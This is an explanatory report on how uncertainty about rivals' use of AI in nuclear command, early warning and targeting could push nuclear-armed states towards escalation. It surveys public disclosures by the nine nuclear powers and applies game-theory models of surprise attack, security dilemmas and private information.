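# Mistrust and time pressure between nuclear rivals who do not know how far the other uses AI

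## What do nuclear rivals not know about each other's AI, and why does it matter?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reports in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that all nine are both modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI). None of them has a clear picture of how far the others have gone with AI. That ignorance may be dangerous whatever the AI does, though researchers have argued this far more often than they have tested it.

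### Deterrence and the machinery behind it

A threat to retaliate is credible only if enough weapons would survive the first strike. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States secure it largely by hiding their missiles, on submarines under the sea and on trucks that keep moving. Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's weapons and command system rather than on its cities. A government that thought its rival could find and destroy most of its arsenal in one strike would have a reason to fire first, or to fire at the first sign of trouble.

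Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) adds a longer-term requirement, that no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear force, and ties both to each country's confidence that its adversaries could not undermine its deterrent. A country can lose that confidence even if its deterrent, such as a fleet of nuclear-armed submarines, is as safe as before.

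Leaders form that belief, and act on it, through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, order the use of its own weapons and keep control of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) lists the functions the American system must perform: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. Shanahan, a general who formerly headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Far more ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them or could.

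In some crises leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate, but under launch on warning they may have only minutes. A state that follows this practice launches its retaliatory strike when sensors indicate an attack, before the first warhead lands. No explosion has yet confirmed the attack, so the leader has to rely on instruments and analysts. Each side therefore has a stake in the quality of the other's warning system, because a false alarm could lead its rival to launch against it.

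### Automation is older than machine learning

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, begins its account of American automation in the late 1950s with the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. This system used the world's first computer network to correlate radar tracks of incoming bombers and to cue fighters and missiles against them, which had previously required many people working quickly. When missiles replaced bombers as the main threat and left far less time to respond, the United States relied more on automation. The Soviet Union studied or fielded automated systems for early warning, missile defence and command over the same decades.

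Much of this software follows rules that engineers wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile-warning programs of this type, which use satellite or ground sensor data to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace why. Nuclear planners have historically favoured such systems.

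In machine learning, engineers fit a model to past examples so that it learns the pattern, instead of writing the rule themselves. Deep learning does this with many stacked layers of computation. Such models are much better than hand-written rules at classifying images or picking out an acoustic signature, but they have weaknesses that SIPRI groups as bias, brittleness and lack of transparency. Brittleness matters a good deal here because a model that performs well on data like its training data can fail on unfamiliar data, and there are no examples of a real nuclear missile attack to train on.

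People tend to call the newest computing "AI" and to drop the label once a technique becomes routine, as SIPRI's 2020 report observes. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. In the same month Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, citing as one example Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Part of this disagreement is probably about what counts as AI, so even someone with full access to a rival's files may find no single answer to whether it uses AI in its NC3. A more useful notion is AI integration, meaning where, how deeply and with how much authority a state uses AI in its forces, intelligence and decision-making.

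### Where AI can enter

Sensing and early warning are the obvious places to use AI. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), present systems are semi-automated and rely on people to interpret the data. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. A model could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or monitor the sensors for malfunctions, which would be valuable because technical faults caused several past false alarms. Agahi also distinguishes detecting a rocket launch from judging whether it is an attack, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

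Beyond radar monitoring, AI can be used for intelligence fusion, which merges satellite, radar and other reporting into one account of what the rival is doing. It can also support planning and decisions by assessing a situation, drafting options or recommending one. US effort is going into these uses. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), said nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

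These analytical uses carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Shanahan expects the bias to be worst under short deadlines, ambiguity and extreme stress, conditions typical of a nuclear crisis. He also notes that an assessment can pass through several offices on its way up, so the people at the top may not know that AI shaped it.

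AI in conventional forces matters because nuclear and non-nuclear forces share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. Software that a navy bought to hunt ordinary submarines might also help it find those that carry nuclear missiles. In an example from SIPRI, a state uses AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both kinds of forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Scharre and Depp mention work on using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattacks.

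States could also automate the weapons themselves. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. In principle, a state could also automate the launch decision. The Cold War precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which reportedly allows for some automated retaliation. Scholars still discuss the idea, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Launch gets most of the public attention, which is why Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist, objects to the slogan "no AI in NC3" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He wants AI throughout warning and detection, with the president alone deciding on use.

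### Four things a state does not know about its rival

A government that wants to know how far its rival has gone with AI needs to find out where the rival uses it, how well it works, how much authority people give it, and what it will soon be able to do. The government may learn one of these but not the others. Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a crisis over a disputed strait.

State A moves its surveillance aircraft closer to B's coast, partly to see better and partly to show resolve. If an analyst in B studies the radar tracks, she may remember that A did the same before a harmless exercise last spring. A model trained on past deployments might classify the flights as preparation for a strike, or might not flag them at all. A does not know where B's intelligence service uses AI models, so it cannot predict how B will interpret the move. In the same ChinaTalk conversation,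 Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the US National Security Council, calls the way each military integrates AI "a well-kept secret".

Suppose A learns that B has software for locating submarines. A knows the programme's name, budget and contractor, but not the software's error rate. If the software works, A is losing its second-strike capability. If it produces too many false contacts to be useful, nothing has changed. B's commanders may be unsure themselves, having tried it only in exercises. McDonnell and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a nuclear risk in its own right, because leaders' choices in a crisis depend partly on their estimate of the military balance, and AI makes that balance hard to estimate. Combat use gives outsiders some information. Agahi, warning against AI-generated assessments that nobody has adequately checked, cites the strike of 28 February 2026 on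 a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. One such disaster shows that a targeting process can fail, but gives a foreign planner little idea of how often.

How much authority a state gives its AI is even harder to judge from outside. Suppose State A fires a conventional missile at a radar site, and State B's warning software classifies the launch as a possible nuclear attack. An officer in B might compare the alert with other sensors before passing it up the chain, or she might confirm whatever is on the screen because she has only ninety seconds left. A may not know which to expect. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said they intend to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use, but either response would satisfy such a pledge. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds general agreement that human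 control matters but no consensus on how to define it or put it into practice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, says it is unclear what counts as meaningful control when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when events move so fast that they have to.

The last unknown is what the other side's AI will be able to do in the future, and better spying can reduce that uncertainty but not remove it. Midway through the crisis, A's intelligence chief reports that B cannot track A's mobile launchers today but might be able to in a year or two with better models. Even B's engineers could not give a firm date. A's president has to decide whether to settle the dispute, wait, or press harder while the arsenal is still secure. When SIPRI presented its 2020 findings, it warned that the military pursuit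 of AI could harm relations between nuclear-armed states even before anyone had developed or deployed a nuclear application.

### The claim and the opposing claim

The argument that this ignorance raises the risk of nuclear war runs as a chain:

1. A state cannot establish how its rival uses AI, how good that AI is, who is in charge of it, or what is coming next.
2. Its planners fill the gap with assumptions worse than the truth, since the cost of being caught out looks higher than the cost of over-preparing.
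3. On those assumptions the state acts earlier or more harshly than it otherwise would. It might raise the alert level of its forces, loosen its own controls on launch, or in the extreme strike first.
4. The rival observes the action without seeing the doubt that produced it, takes it as hostile, and responds in kind.

SIPRI's 2020 report argues that the adoption "or perceived adoption" of new AI capabilities could make a nuclear-armed state fear for its deterrent, and that the state might then raise its alert status or automate its launch policies. The report compares this to how states have reacted to missile defence programmes. Shanahan likewise thinks that the mere perception of AI in a rival's nuclear command could be destabilising.

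This question is narrower than the usual debate about AI and nuclear weapons, which concerns what the technology will do once it is in place. According to McDonnell and colleagues, early work in that debate was almost entirely about dangers, while later work also considered benefits, such as fewer false alarms and more time for leaders. Even a system that eliminated false alarms could frighten a rival that did not know what it was for. A state with no AI in or near its nuclear forces could cause the same fear if its rival believed otherwise.

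The opposing claim is that the same ignorance makes leaders cautious. A president who cannot tell whether a first strike would succeed has a reason not to order one, and a general who does not know how the rival's software will classify a probing flight has a reason not to send it. Both claims can grant that leaders fear the worst, but they disagree about whether leaders act more on fear of what the rival may do if they wait or on fear of what may go wrong if they act. It is also possible that doubt about AI matters little to leaders compared with older worries about warheads, missiles and territory. McGuire recalls that when he proposed in 2021 that the United States rule out AI in nuclear decisions, Defense Department officials found the idea odd, and that it got into the 2022 nuclear review partly because they had bigger things to worry about.

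## What can nuclear-armed states see of each other's military AI today?

Satellite images let outsiders count a country's missile silos, which take months to dig, but not its AI systems. According to SIPRI, American officials cite the growing number of Chinese silos as one sign that Beijing may be moving towards launch on warning. They may be wrong about China's intentions, but anyone with good satellite images can check the number of silos. For military AI, as of late 2026, outsiders have to rely on official pledges, a few speeches and procurement notices, reports from recent wars, and a good deal of inference.

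### Why AI is harder to observe than missiles

From orbit, a warning centre looks the same whether its computers run hand-written rules or a neural network. Preparations for a new system can be just as hard to spot. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian strategic bombers and early-warning radar sites. According to a Kyiv Post report cited by SIPRI, the Ukrainians trained the AI for one such operation at an aviation museum, where Russian intelligence had little reason to look.

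AI also moves easily between civilian and military use. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, seeks AI software that would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. A foreign analyst could study everything a bidder sells to civilian customers and still not know how its software performs on classified sensor data. American analysts have the same difficulty with China. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, explains that China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to merge civilian innovation with military applications. American analysts can therefore rule out few capable Chinese firms as possible military suppliers.

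A ballistic missile goes through years of test flights, which foreign radars can follow, whereas engineers can replace an AI model overnight. DIU wants components that engineers can upgrade separately, and software that revises its estimates of weapons' performance in real time. If a spy stole an accurate test report on such a system, it might be out of date within a month, because a newer version might make fewer mistakes or different ones.

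Procurement notices are among the most detailed public evidence, but they show what a military wants, which may be far from what it has. In a notice seeking AI to identify space and missile threats, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) set a maximum delay of five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, and said it would prefer two. DIU was accepting proposals until 24 September 2026, so these figures are goals. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) covered the notice and listed partnerships on AI for missile defence between Northrop Grumman and Camgian and between BAE and Scale AI. A reader in Moscow or Beijing cannot tell from any of this whether the software works or who will use it. The firmest fact DIU discloses is that the Pentagon's existing tools have trouble telling apart objects that are close together.

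### The United States

Saltini considers the United States more open about its military and nuclear strategy than Russia or China, and most of the published work on AI in nuclear command concerns American systems. The main official commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy in which the Biden administration promised to keep "a human in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that none of the other four nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made this official policy before.

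Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has been less precise. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee in March that AI, autonomous weapons and new sensors were changing the character of war (The Washington Times, 2026). At the command's annual Deterrence Symposium, he said the Pentagon was modernising NC3, fielding advanced conventional capabilities and integrating AI (Defense Daily, *STRATCOM*). He may have meant three separate efforts, but a Russian listener could just as easily conclude that the AI was going into NC3.

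The 2026 war against Iran offers evidence of actual use. According to Agahi, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly shortened targeting. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in June that AI supported intelligence analysis and planning in the war. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from the same month, goes much further, crediting AI-driven intelligence with the killing of Iran's supreme leader and many of his commanders and arguing that the same technology is coming to the nuclear arsenal. The evidence for that last claim is thin, consisting of contract records and remarks by commanders. The records include a $200 million Air Force contract with Rhombus Power for an AI platform for strategic decision-making, but the contract does not show that nuclear planners use the platform.

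Specialists disagree even about how fast the American military is moving. In June, Scharre and Depp said nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat". Three months later, Kimball (2026), of the Arms Control Association, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to bring AI into their conventional systems and their nuclear command. Kimball names no nuclear programme in support, so Scharre and Depp's more specific account is probably the better guide to American priorities. But a foreign planner who has to allow for the worse case might still prepare for the race Kimball describes. Outsiders do not know which AI-produced assessments, if any, would reach the people briefing the president in a nuclear crisis, or how officers would check them.

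### China and Russia

China's clearest official statement came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Saltini's earlier survey, Chinese official sources described command and decision-making as a major area for military AI and stressed better early warning, but did not say what role AI should have in nuclear systems.

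From what they can see, foreign analysts believe that China is fielding over-the-horizon radars, early-warning satellites and radars that detect low-flying cruise missiles, and that the data go to joint command posts. AI would be useful in such a network, but SIPRI reports no direct link between AI and the network so far. China's Taijing-4 03 satellite has photographed the US Navy base at Norfolk, Virginia. Observers believe that it carries AI processors to identify targets quickly, but this is an inference.

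China uses the term NC3 mainly for command and control software, while the United States uses it for the whole chain from sensors to launch orders. If Beijing gave an assurance about its NC3, an American reader might think it covered more than Beijing meant.

Chinese writing on American AI also relies on inference. In a 2018 paper, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University wrote that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers, which would threaten their ability to retaliate "once it reaches maturity", in SIPRI's translation. Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, raised a different problem in January 2025. He argued that the opacity of AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems complicates decision-making, and that people would doubt the system's conclusions in an emergency.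 The Chinese government has also called on nuclear-armed states not to use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic assets, so it evidently considers such strikes possible.

Russia has disclosed less. Saltini sorted public sources on the five recognised nuclear powers by function, from early warning to secure communications, and by whether officials or outside experts wrote them. For Russia she lists only outside experts. They wrote that AI already helped to guard patrol routes and supported day-to-day decisions, and some saw a possible role for it in transmitting launch orders semi-automatically. Otherwise, analysts have to interpret military doctrine and senior officers' remarks.

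One such officer is Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. In December 2024 he told the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He confirmed that his forces were introducing AI for some routine operations, but did not say where, and added that even this had not been "fully studied and worked out". His objection to going further was practical, so better software might remove it.

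Western studies find broad agreement among Russian experts that people should remain central to any decision on nuclear use, but SIPRI found no clear official position. According to Saltini, Russia sees military AI as a necessary investment because other countries are spending heavily on it to gain superiority. Outsiders do not know whether AI has any part in Perimeter, the Cold War system for retaliation.

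### Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in committing to human control. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in 2025, the British Ministry of Defence replied that research into the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, without confirming or ruling out present use. Saltini thinks Britain is likely to find AI useful for warning, decision support and communication with submarines on patrol, but she infers this from the country's reliance on submarines, because officials have said almost nothing about it.

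French official sources discuss AI for early warning and for comparing courses of action, but without mentioning nuclear weapons. Saltini attributes this to the French view that current AI is too immature to include in doctrine, and to France's traditionally conservative public debate about the nuclear deterrent. French officials worry less about their own use of AI than about other nuclear powers relying on it too much.

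In October 2025 SIPRI listed India with Russia, Israel and North Korea as states that had no clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons. India has now stated one. The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports that India's delegate, Manish Tewari, told a committee of the UN General Assembly that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan accepted a similar principle in 2024 when it endorsed an international blueprint on military AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore now publicly supported some form of human control.

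India and Pakistan have said much less about what their forces use. SIPRI links Pakistan's development of multiple-warhead missiles partly to AI in Indian missile defences. It also reports that the BrahMos cruise missiles India fired at Pakistan in May 2025 had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Its source for this is an article from a Pakistani research institute, so the technical detail about India's missiles comes from Pakistan.

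Israel does not officially acknowledge its nuclear arsenal, so it is unlikely to describe the software around it publicly. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces allows pre-emptive use if the country comes under attack, but the government has taken no clear position on AI in those forces.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

In common usage, a system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it. SIPRI warns that a state promising "human control" could mean either arrangement.

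The pledges also cover different stages of the process. The American pledge of 2022 covers "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. The statement with China and India's pledge cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep a narrower pledge like these while software did nearly all the work before the decision.

Kimball describes how commanders under pressure might receive a menu of response options generated by an algorithm. Suppose a program combines reports of several missile launches, rates a nuclear attack as 85 per cent likely, and presents the president with three ways to retaliate, but not the option of waiting for another satellite to confirm the launches. If the president picks one of the three, a human has made the decision, but the program supplied both the probability and the alternatives. A rival trying to predict the president's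 response would need to know what the program tends to leave out, and could not learn this from a pledge to keep a human in the loop. Saltini finds that all five recognised nuclear powers accept AI in supporting roles such as early warning, and that there has been little debate about how much those roles shape the decision.

The DIU notice shows how the ambiguity arises in practice. DIU wants alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The notice does not mention nuclear command, and the software may never be used for it. But a president in a nuclear crisis would need information about missile threats, which the software is supposed to produce. If Strategic Command later used the software, an automated alert might count as an action "critical to informing" the president's decision. The Pentagon may have a firm view on whether it would, but a Chinese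 analyst could not work that out from the two documents.

For conventional weapons, the United States uses a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defenders of this wording argue that "in the loop" wrongly suggests that a person supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is seldom possible. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected any discussion of degrees of human involvement. When the same sensor or network serves both conventional and nuclear forces, outsiders cannot tell which standard applies to it.

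### Where conventional and nuclear forces share systems

Much of this sharing takes place in space. In March 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told senators that navigation, communications, real-time intelligence and missile warning depend on space systems. According to Vergun, in *Leaders say nuclear forces, space domain paramount to national security*, he added that these systems had been critical to recent operations, including Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. If AI helped American forces use them to find targets in Iran, a Chinese officer would have reason to ask whether it could find other targets, but could not tell from the campaign whether the software also has a nuclear task.

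Nuclear and other missions also share a command. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll describes Strategic Command's six responsibilities, which include nuclear operations, NC3 and global strike. The Department of War (2026) quotes him as saying that the command underpins all of the department's operational plans. A foreign intelligence service that discovered an AI planning tool at Strategic Command would still have to find out which of these missions the tool served.

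In *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, treats this entanglement as a source of danger separate from the use of AI inside NC3 and from changes in the nuclear balance. CNAS also argues that the risk depends partly on whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure. Software shared between conventional operations and nuclear warning could become one, because the same fault would affect both.

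Conventional attacks have already come close to nuclear systems. Ukrainian drones damaged radar sites in Russia's early-warning network, although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. One of India's BrahMos strikes hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Kimball cites this strike as a case of AI-enabled weapons hitting infrastructure related to nuclear forces, while SIPRI says only that the base was near the command centres. India may simply have wanted to hit an air base, but as the missiles came in, Pakistani officers also had to consider that India might be attacking nuclear infrastructure.

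Several states have said they might answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. According to Saltini, Russian doctrine treats an attack on nuclear command as possible grounds for nuclear use. In 2018 the United States said it would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Cyber operations are especially easy to misread. American and Chinese experts who studied the problem together warned about spying on nuclear command networks, and about attacks on shared systems by states with no nuclear purpose. They also warned that a third party might attack to provoke a conflict.

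"Left of launch" operations combine these worries. They target a missile before it leaves the ground, which is to the left of launch on a timeline. The New Republic traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy, who wanted such methods as a cheaper and more sustainable form of missile defence. The magazine says these methods had worked against North Korean missile tests under Obama. The term has since expanded to include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. About five years after the memo, the first Trump administration made attack operations part of its missile defence policy, alongside interceptors. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept the American description of it as defence.

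AI could help with left-of-launch operations by predicting a launch, finding the missile or strengthening a cyberattack on the opponent's nuclear command. Public evidence that it already does so is indirect. According to The New Republic, Rhombus Power tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government client, and the magazine infers that this work could serve left-of-launch operations. The company's main product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) proved accurate. Without a list of what the software predicted, that rate is a poor guide to its reliability for nuclear warning, because a routine exercise is easier to forecast than an attack. A North Korean general who read the figure would still have to consider that American commanders might act on a false prediction.

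Rhombus officials described a more reassuring use to Politico, saying their software had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it resembled. This is a vendor's account of its own product. If it is accurate, an American company's close surveillance of Pakistan's bases helped Pakistan avoid a dangerous misunderstanding, but it also gives Pakistan a reason to hide them better.

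## How can not knowing push two states that want peace towards war?

Doubt about a rival's AI can lead a government into war without giving it any reason to want one. Most of the theory of how this happens comes from economists and political scientists who studied the hard case of two states that would both rather have peace and would fight only to protect themselves from each other. Their models concern weapons in general, but they apply to AI because their results depend on what each side knows about the other, and rivals know very little about each other's AI.

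### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so. Either might fire in self-defence, even though the other would only have fired for the same reason. Schelling, an economist, saw the same danger between two nuclear powers if a first strike by either could destroy much of the other's arsenal.

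He wanted to know whether rational people could fall into this trap, or only frightened ones. In his example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, two simultaneous attacks at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking through irrationality or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew both figures. If the chance is 20 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80 per cent on one side and 20 on the other, the side with the 20 per cent chance does better by attacking, and its opponent, foreseeing this, attacks too. In this model, fear of the other side's fear adds to the danger only if the known risk is already enough to make one side attack.

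This fairly reassuring result requires both sides to know the basic risks, and with a rival's military AI neither side does.

Schelling also found conditions under which the danger does grow. One is nervousness, where each man's trembling hand frightens the other. Another is an imperfect warning system, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse. For a given budget, guarding against one mistake means accepting more of the other. A side that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly demand less evidence before it launches, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival then has a reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Better technology does not always help, because some improvements lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

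Schelling thought an agreement to relax these standards would be hard to enforce, because they depend partly on how long officers will wait to be sure, which no inspector can observe. If a machine-learning model screens the data, the standards also depend on the score at which it raises an alarm, which engineers can change without any outward sign.

### A worked example of one leader's choice

Suppose A and B, the two states in the dispute over the strait, are close to war, and A's president must either wait or strike first. This illustration uses invented numbers for how bad each outcome would be for A, on a scale where 100 is the worst.

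| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | d = 100 |
| A strikes | s = 60 | m = 80 |

Let p be the chance that B strikes. Waiting then costs A p × d on average, and striking costs (1 − p) × s + p × m. Waiting is the better choice as long as

p ≤ s / (s + d − m)

With the values in the table, the threshold is 60/80, or 0.75, so the president should hold back unless she thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to attack. Schelling expresses the same rule as odds, comparing the loss from attacking by mistake (60) with the loss from mistakenly holding back (d − m, or 20). Attacking makes sense only if the odds that B will strike are greater than three to one.

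Now suppose B has AI that can find A's mobile launchers. A will lose any missiles it holds back, while those it fires in time can still destroy part of B's arsenal. The penalty for waiting rises from 20 to 60, so m falls to 40 on this scale. The threshold drops to 60/120, or 0.5.

If the president thinks B's AI is equally likely to work or not, the average value of m is 60 and her threshold is 0.6. Suppose she puts the chance of attack at 0.65. She would wait if she knew that B's AI was useless. Because she does not know, she strikes, even though neither state has become more hostile and the AI may not work.

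Ignorance can also prevent a strike. If B's AI does work and the president puts the chance of attack at 55 per cent, she would strike if she knew it worked but waits if she is unsure. On these numbers, doubt raises the risk of a strike when the rival's AI is worse than feared and lowers it when the AI is better. Worst-case planning removes this protection, because if her advisers treat every doubtful system as a working one, she uses the 50 per cent threshold whether or not B's AI works.

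These thresholds are all high enough that a president who put the chance of attack at 5 per cent would wait. Doubt about AI therefore matters to this calculation only if something else has already made an attack look likely.

### How the expectation of attack can grow

The security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe, can make an attack look likely. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978 as a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but any of them can desert to chase a rabbit. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit. Military AI can create the same dilemma. Software that A buys to watch B's missile bases for signs of a surprise attack would also show A where to aim, and B has no way of knowing which use A intends.

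Jervis thought the resulting spiral of suspicion was partly irrational, since states that understood the trap could avoid it. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that even leaders who understand it perfectly can be caught. In their model, two governments each decide whether to build a new weapon. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither built it, but would build if they were sure the other would. They differ in how reluctant they are to build, and each knows only its own reluctance. A very small fraction would build whatever the other did. Governments that are almost as keen then build too, because they might be facing one of that fraction. This gives the next keenest a reason to build, and so on. If enough governments would build at a small risk that the other will, the only equilibrium is one in which they all build.

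Baliga and Sjöström note that the choice could equally be between attacking and holding back. In the example of A and B, neither state knows the other leader's threshold. Suppose the possible thresholds are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and an alarm convinces both sides that the chance of a strike is 0.5. Leaders with thresholds below 0.5 would strike, but they make up only 0.38 of the total. Both sides can work this out, so leaders with thresholds between 0.38 and 0.5 decide to wait. Repeating the reasoning lowers the expected chance of a strike to 0.22, then 0.02, then 0, so neither side attacks.

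If every threshold is 0.3 lower, they run from −0.1 to 0.7. One leader in eight then has a negative threshold, which means he would strike even if he were certain that his rival would not. With no alarm this time, the expected chance of a strike starts at zero. It rises to 0.13 because of those leaders alone, then to 0.28, 0.48, 0.72 and finally 1. These are steps in reasoning, which could take place in a single meeting. Having far fewer aggressors would only slow the process. If the thresholds ran from −0.01 to 0.79, one leader in 80 would strike regardless, and the expected chance would still reach 1, after fourteen steps.

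Fear of a rival's AI could produce much of this shift by raising the penalty for waiting, but it only pushes thresholds down towards zero. A threshold below zero requires a leader who expects to gain from striking first, perhaps because he trusts his own targeting software too much. The spiral can start without such a leader if each side believes the other may have one, and a government that cannot inspect its rival's AI will find this hard to rule out.

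The even spread of thresholds is a strong assumption. If one leader in eight would strike regardless but everyone else had a threshold above 0.2, the expected chance would rise to 0.13 and stay there. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that the contagion stops if leaders on the edge of aggression are rare enough. It also stops if everyone knows one side's preferences. Peace therefore remains possible when each side knows roughly what the other is like, but in their model an even spread of types that includes a few unconditional aggressors always leads to the bad outcome. Nobody knows how the thresholds of real leaders are spread.

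### Why states keep each other guessing

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, explains why two states may not tell each other the truth even when doubt is dangerous. War is costly, so under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason rational states may fail to find it is that each has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent both. For example, before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggests that a deliberate Japanese policy of concealment may have contributed to this. Britain, a recent ally of Japan, had a more accurate view.

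A government may have reason to either overstate or understate what its AI can do. If B's software can track A's submarines, B may keep quiet so that A does not change its patrols. If the software does not work, B may hint that it does to get a better deal over the strait. A therefore learns little from B's boasts or denials, and B cannot easily reassure A even when B is telling the truth.

Nuclear war would be so destructive that two governments could disagree wildly about who would win and still both prefer a settlement. Private information about AI is more likely to affect how far each side pushes a crisis. Schelling describes how a government can enter a situation that it will probably be able to get out of, but may not. Decisions in a crisis can depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished, and what a subordinate does with delegated authority. A government that overrates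 its own AI, or thinks its rival is bluffing, will probably take more such risks.

Fearon's other explanation is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal that both sides would prefer to war. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks, which forestall a strike believed to be imminent, and preventive attacks, which forestall a future shift in power. In both cases, a large and rapid shift in power can make peaceful bargaining fail. B could promise never to use its tracking software for a first strike, but if B broke that promise, A might have too little left to punish it with.

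In Fearon's account, states already have secrets when they start to bargain. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) show why states would acquire secrets even if they began with none. In their models, two states first invest in military capacity and then bargain in a crisis. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, although this creates a risk of war. One intuition is that an opponent who knows exactly what a state could achieve by fighting can offer it the minimum it would accept. Meirowitz and Sartori use the result to explain why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the military balance.

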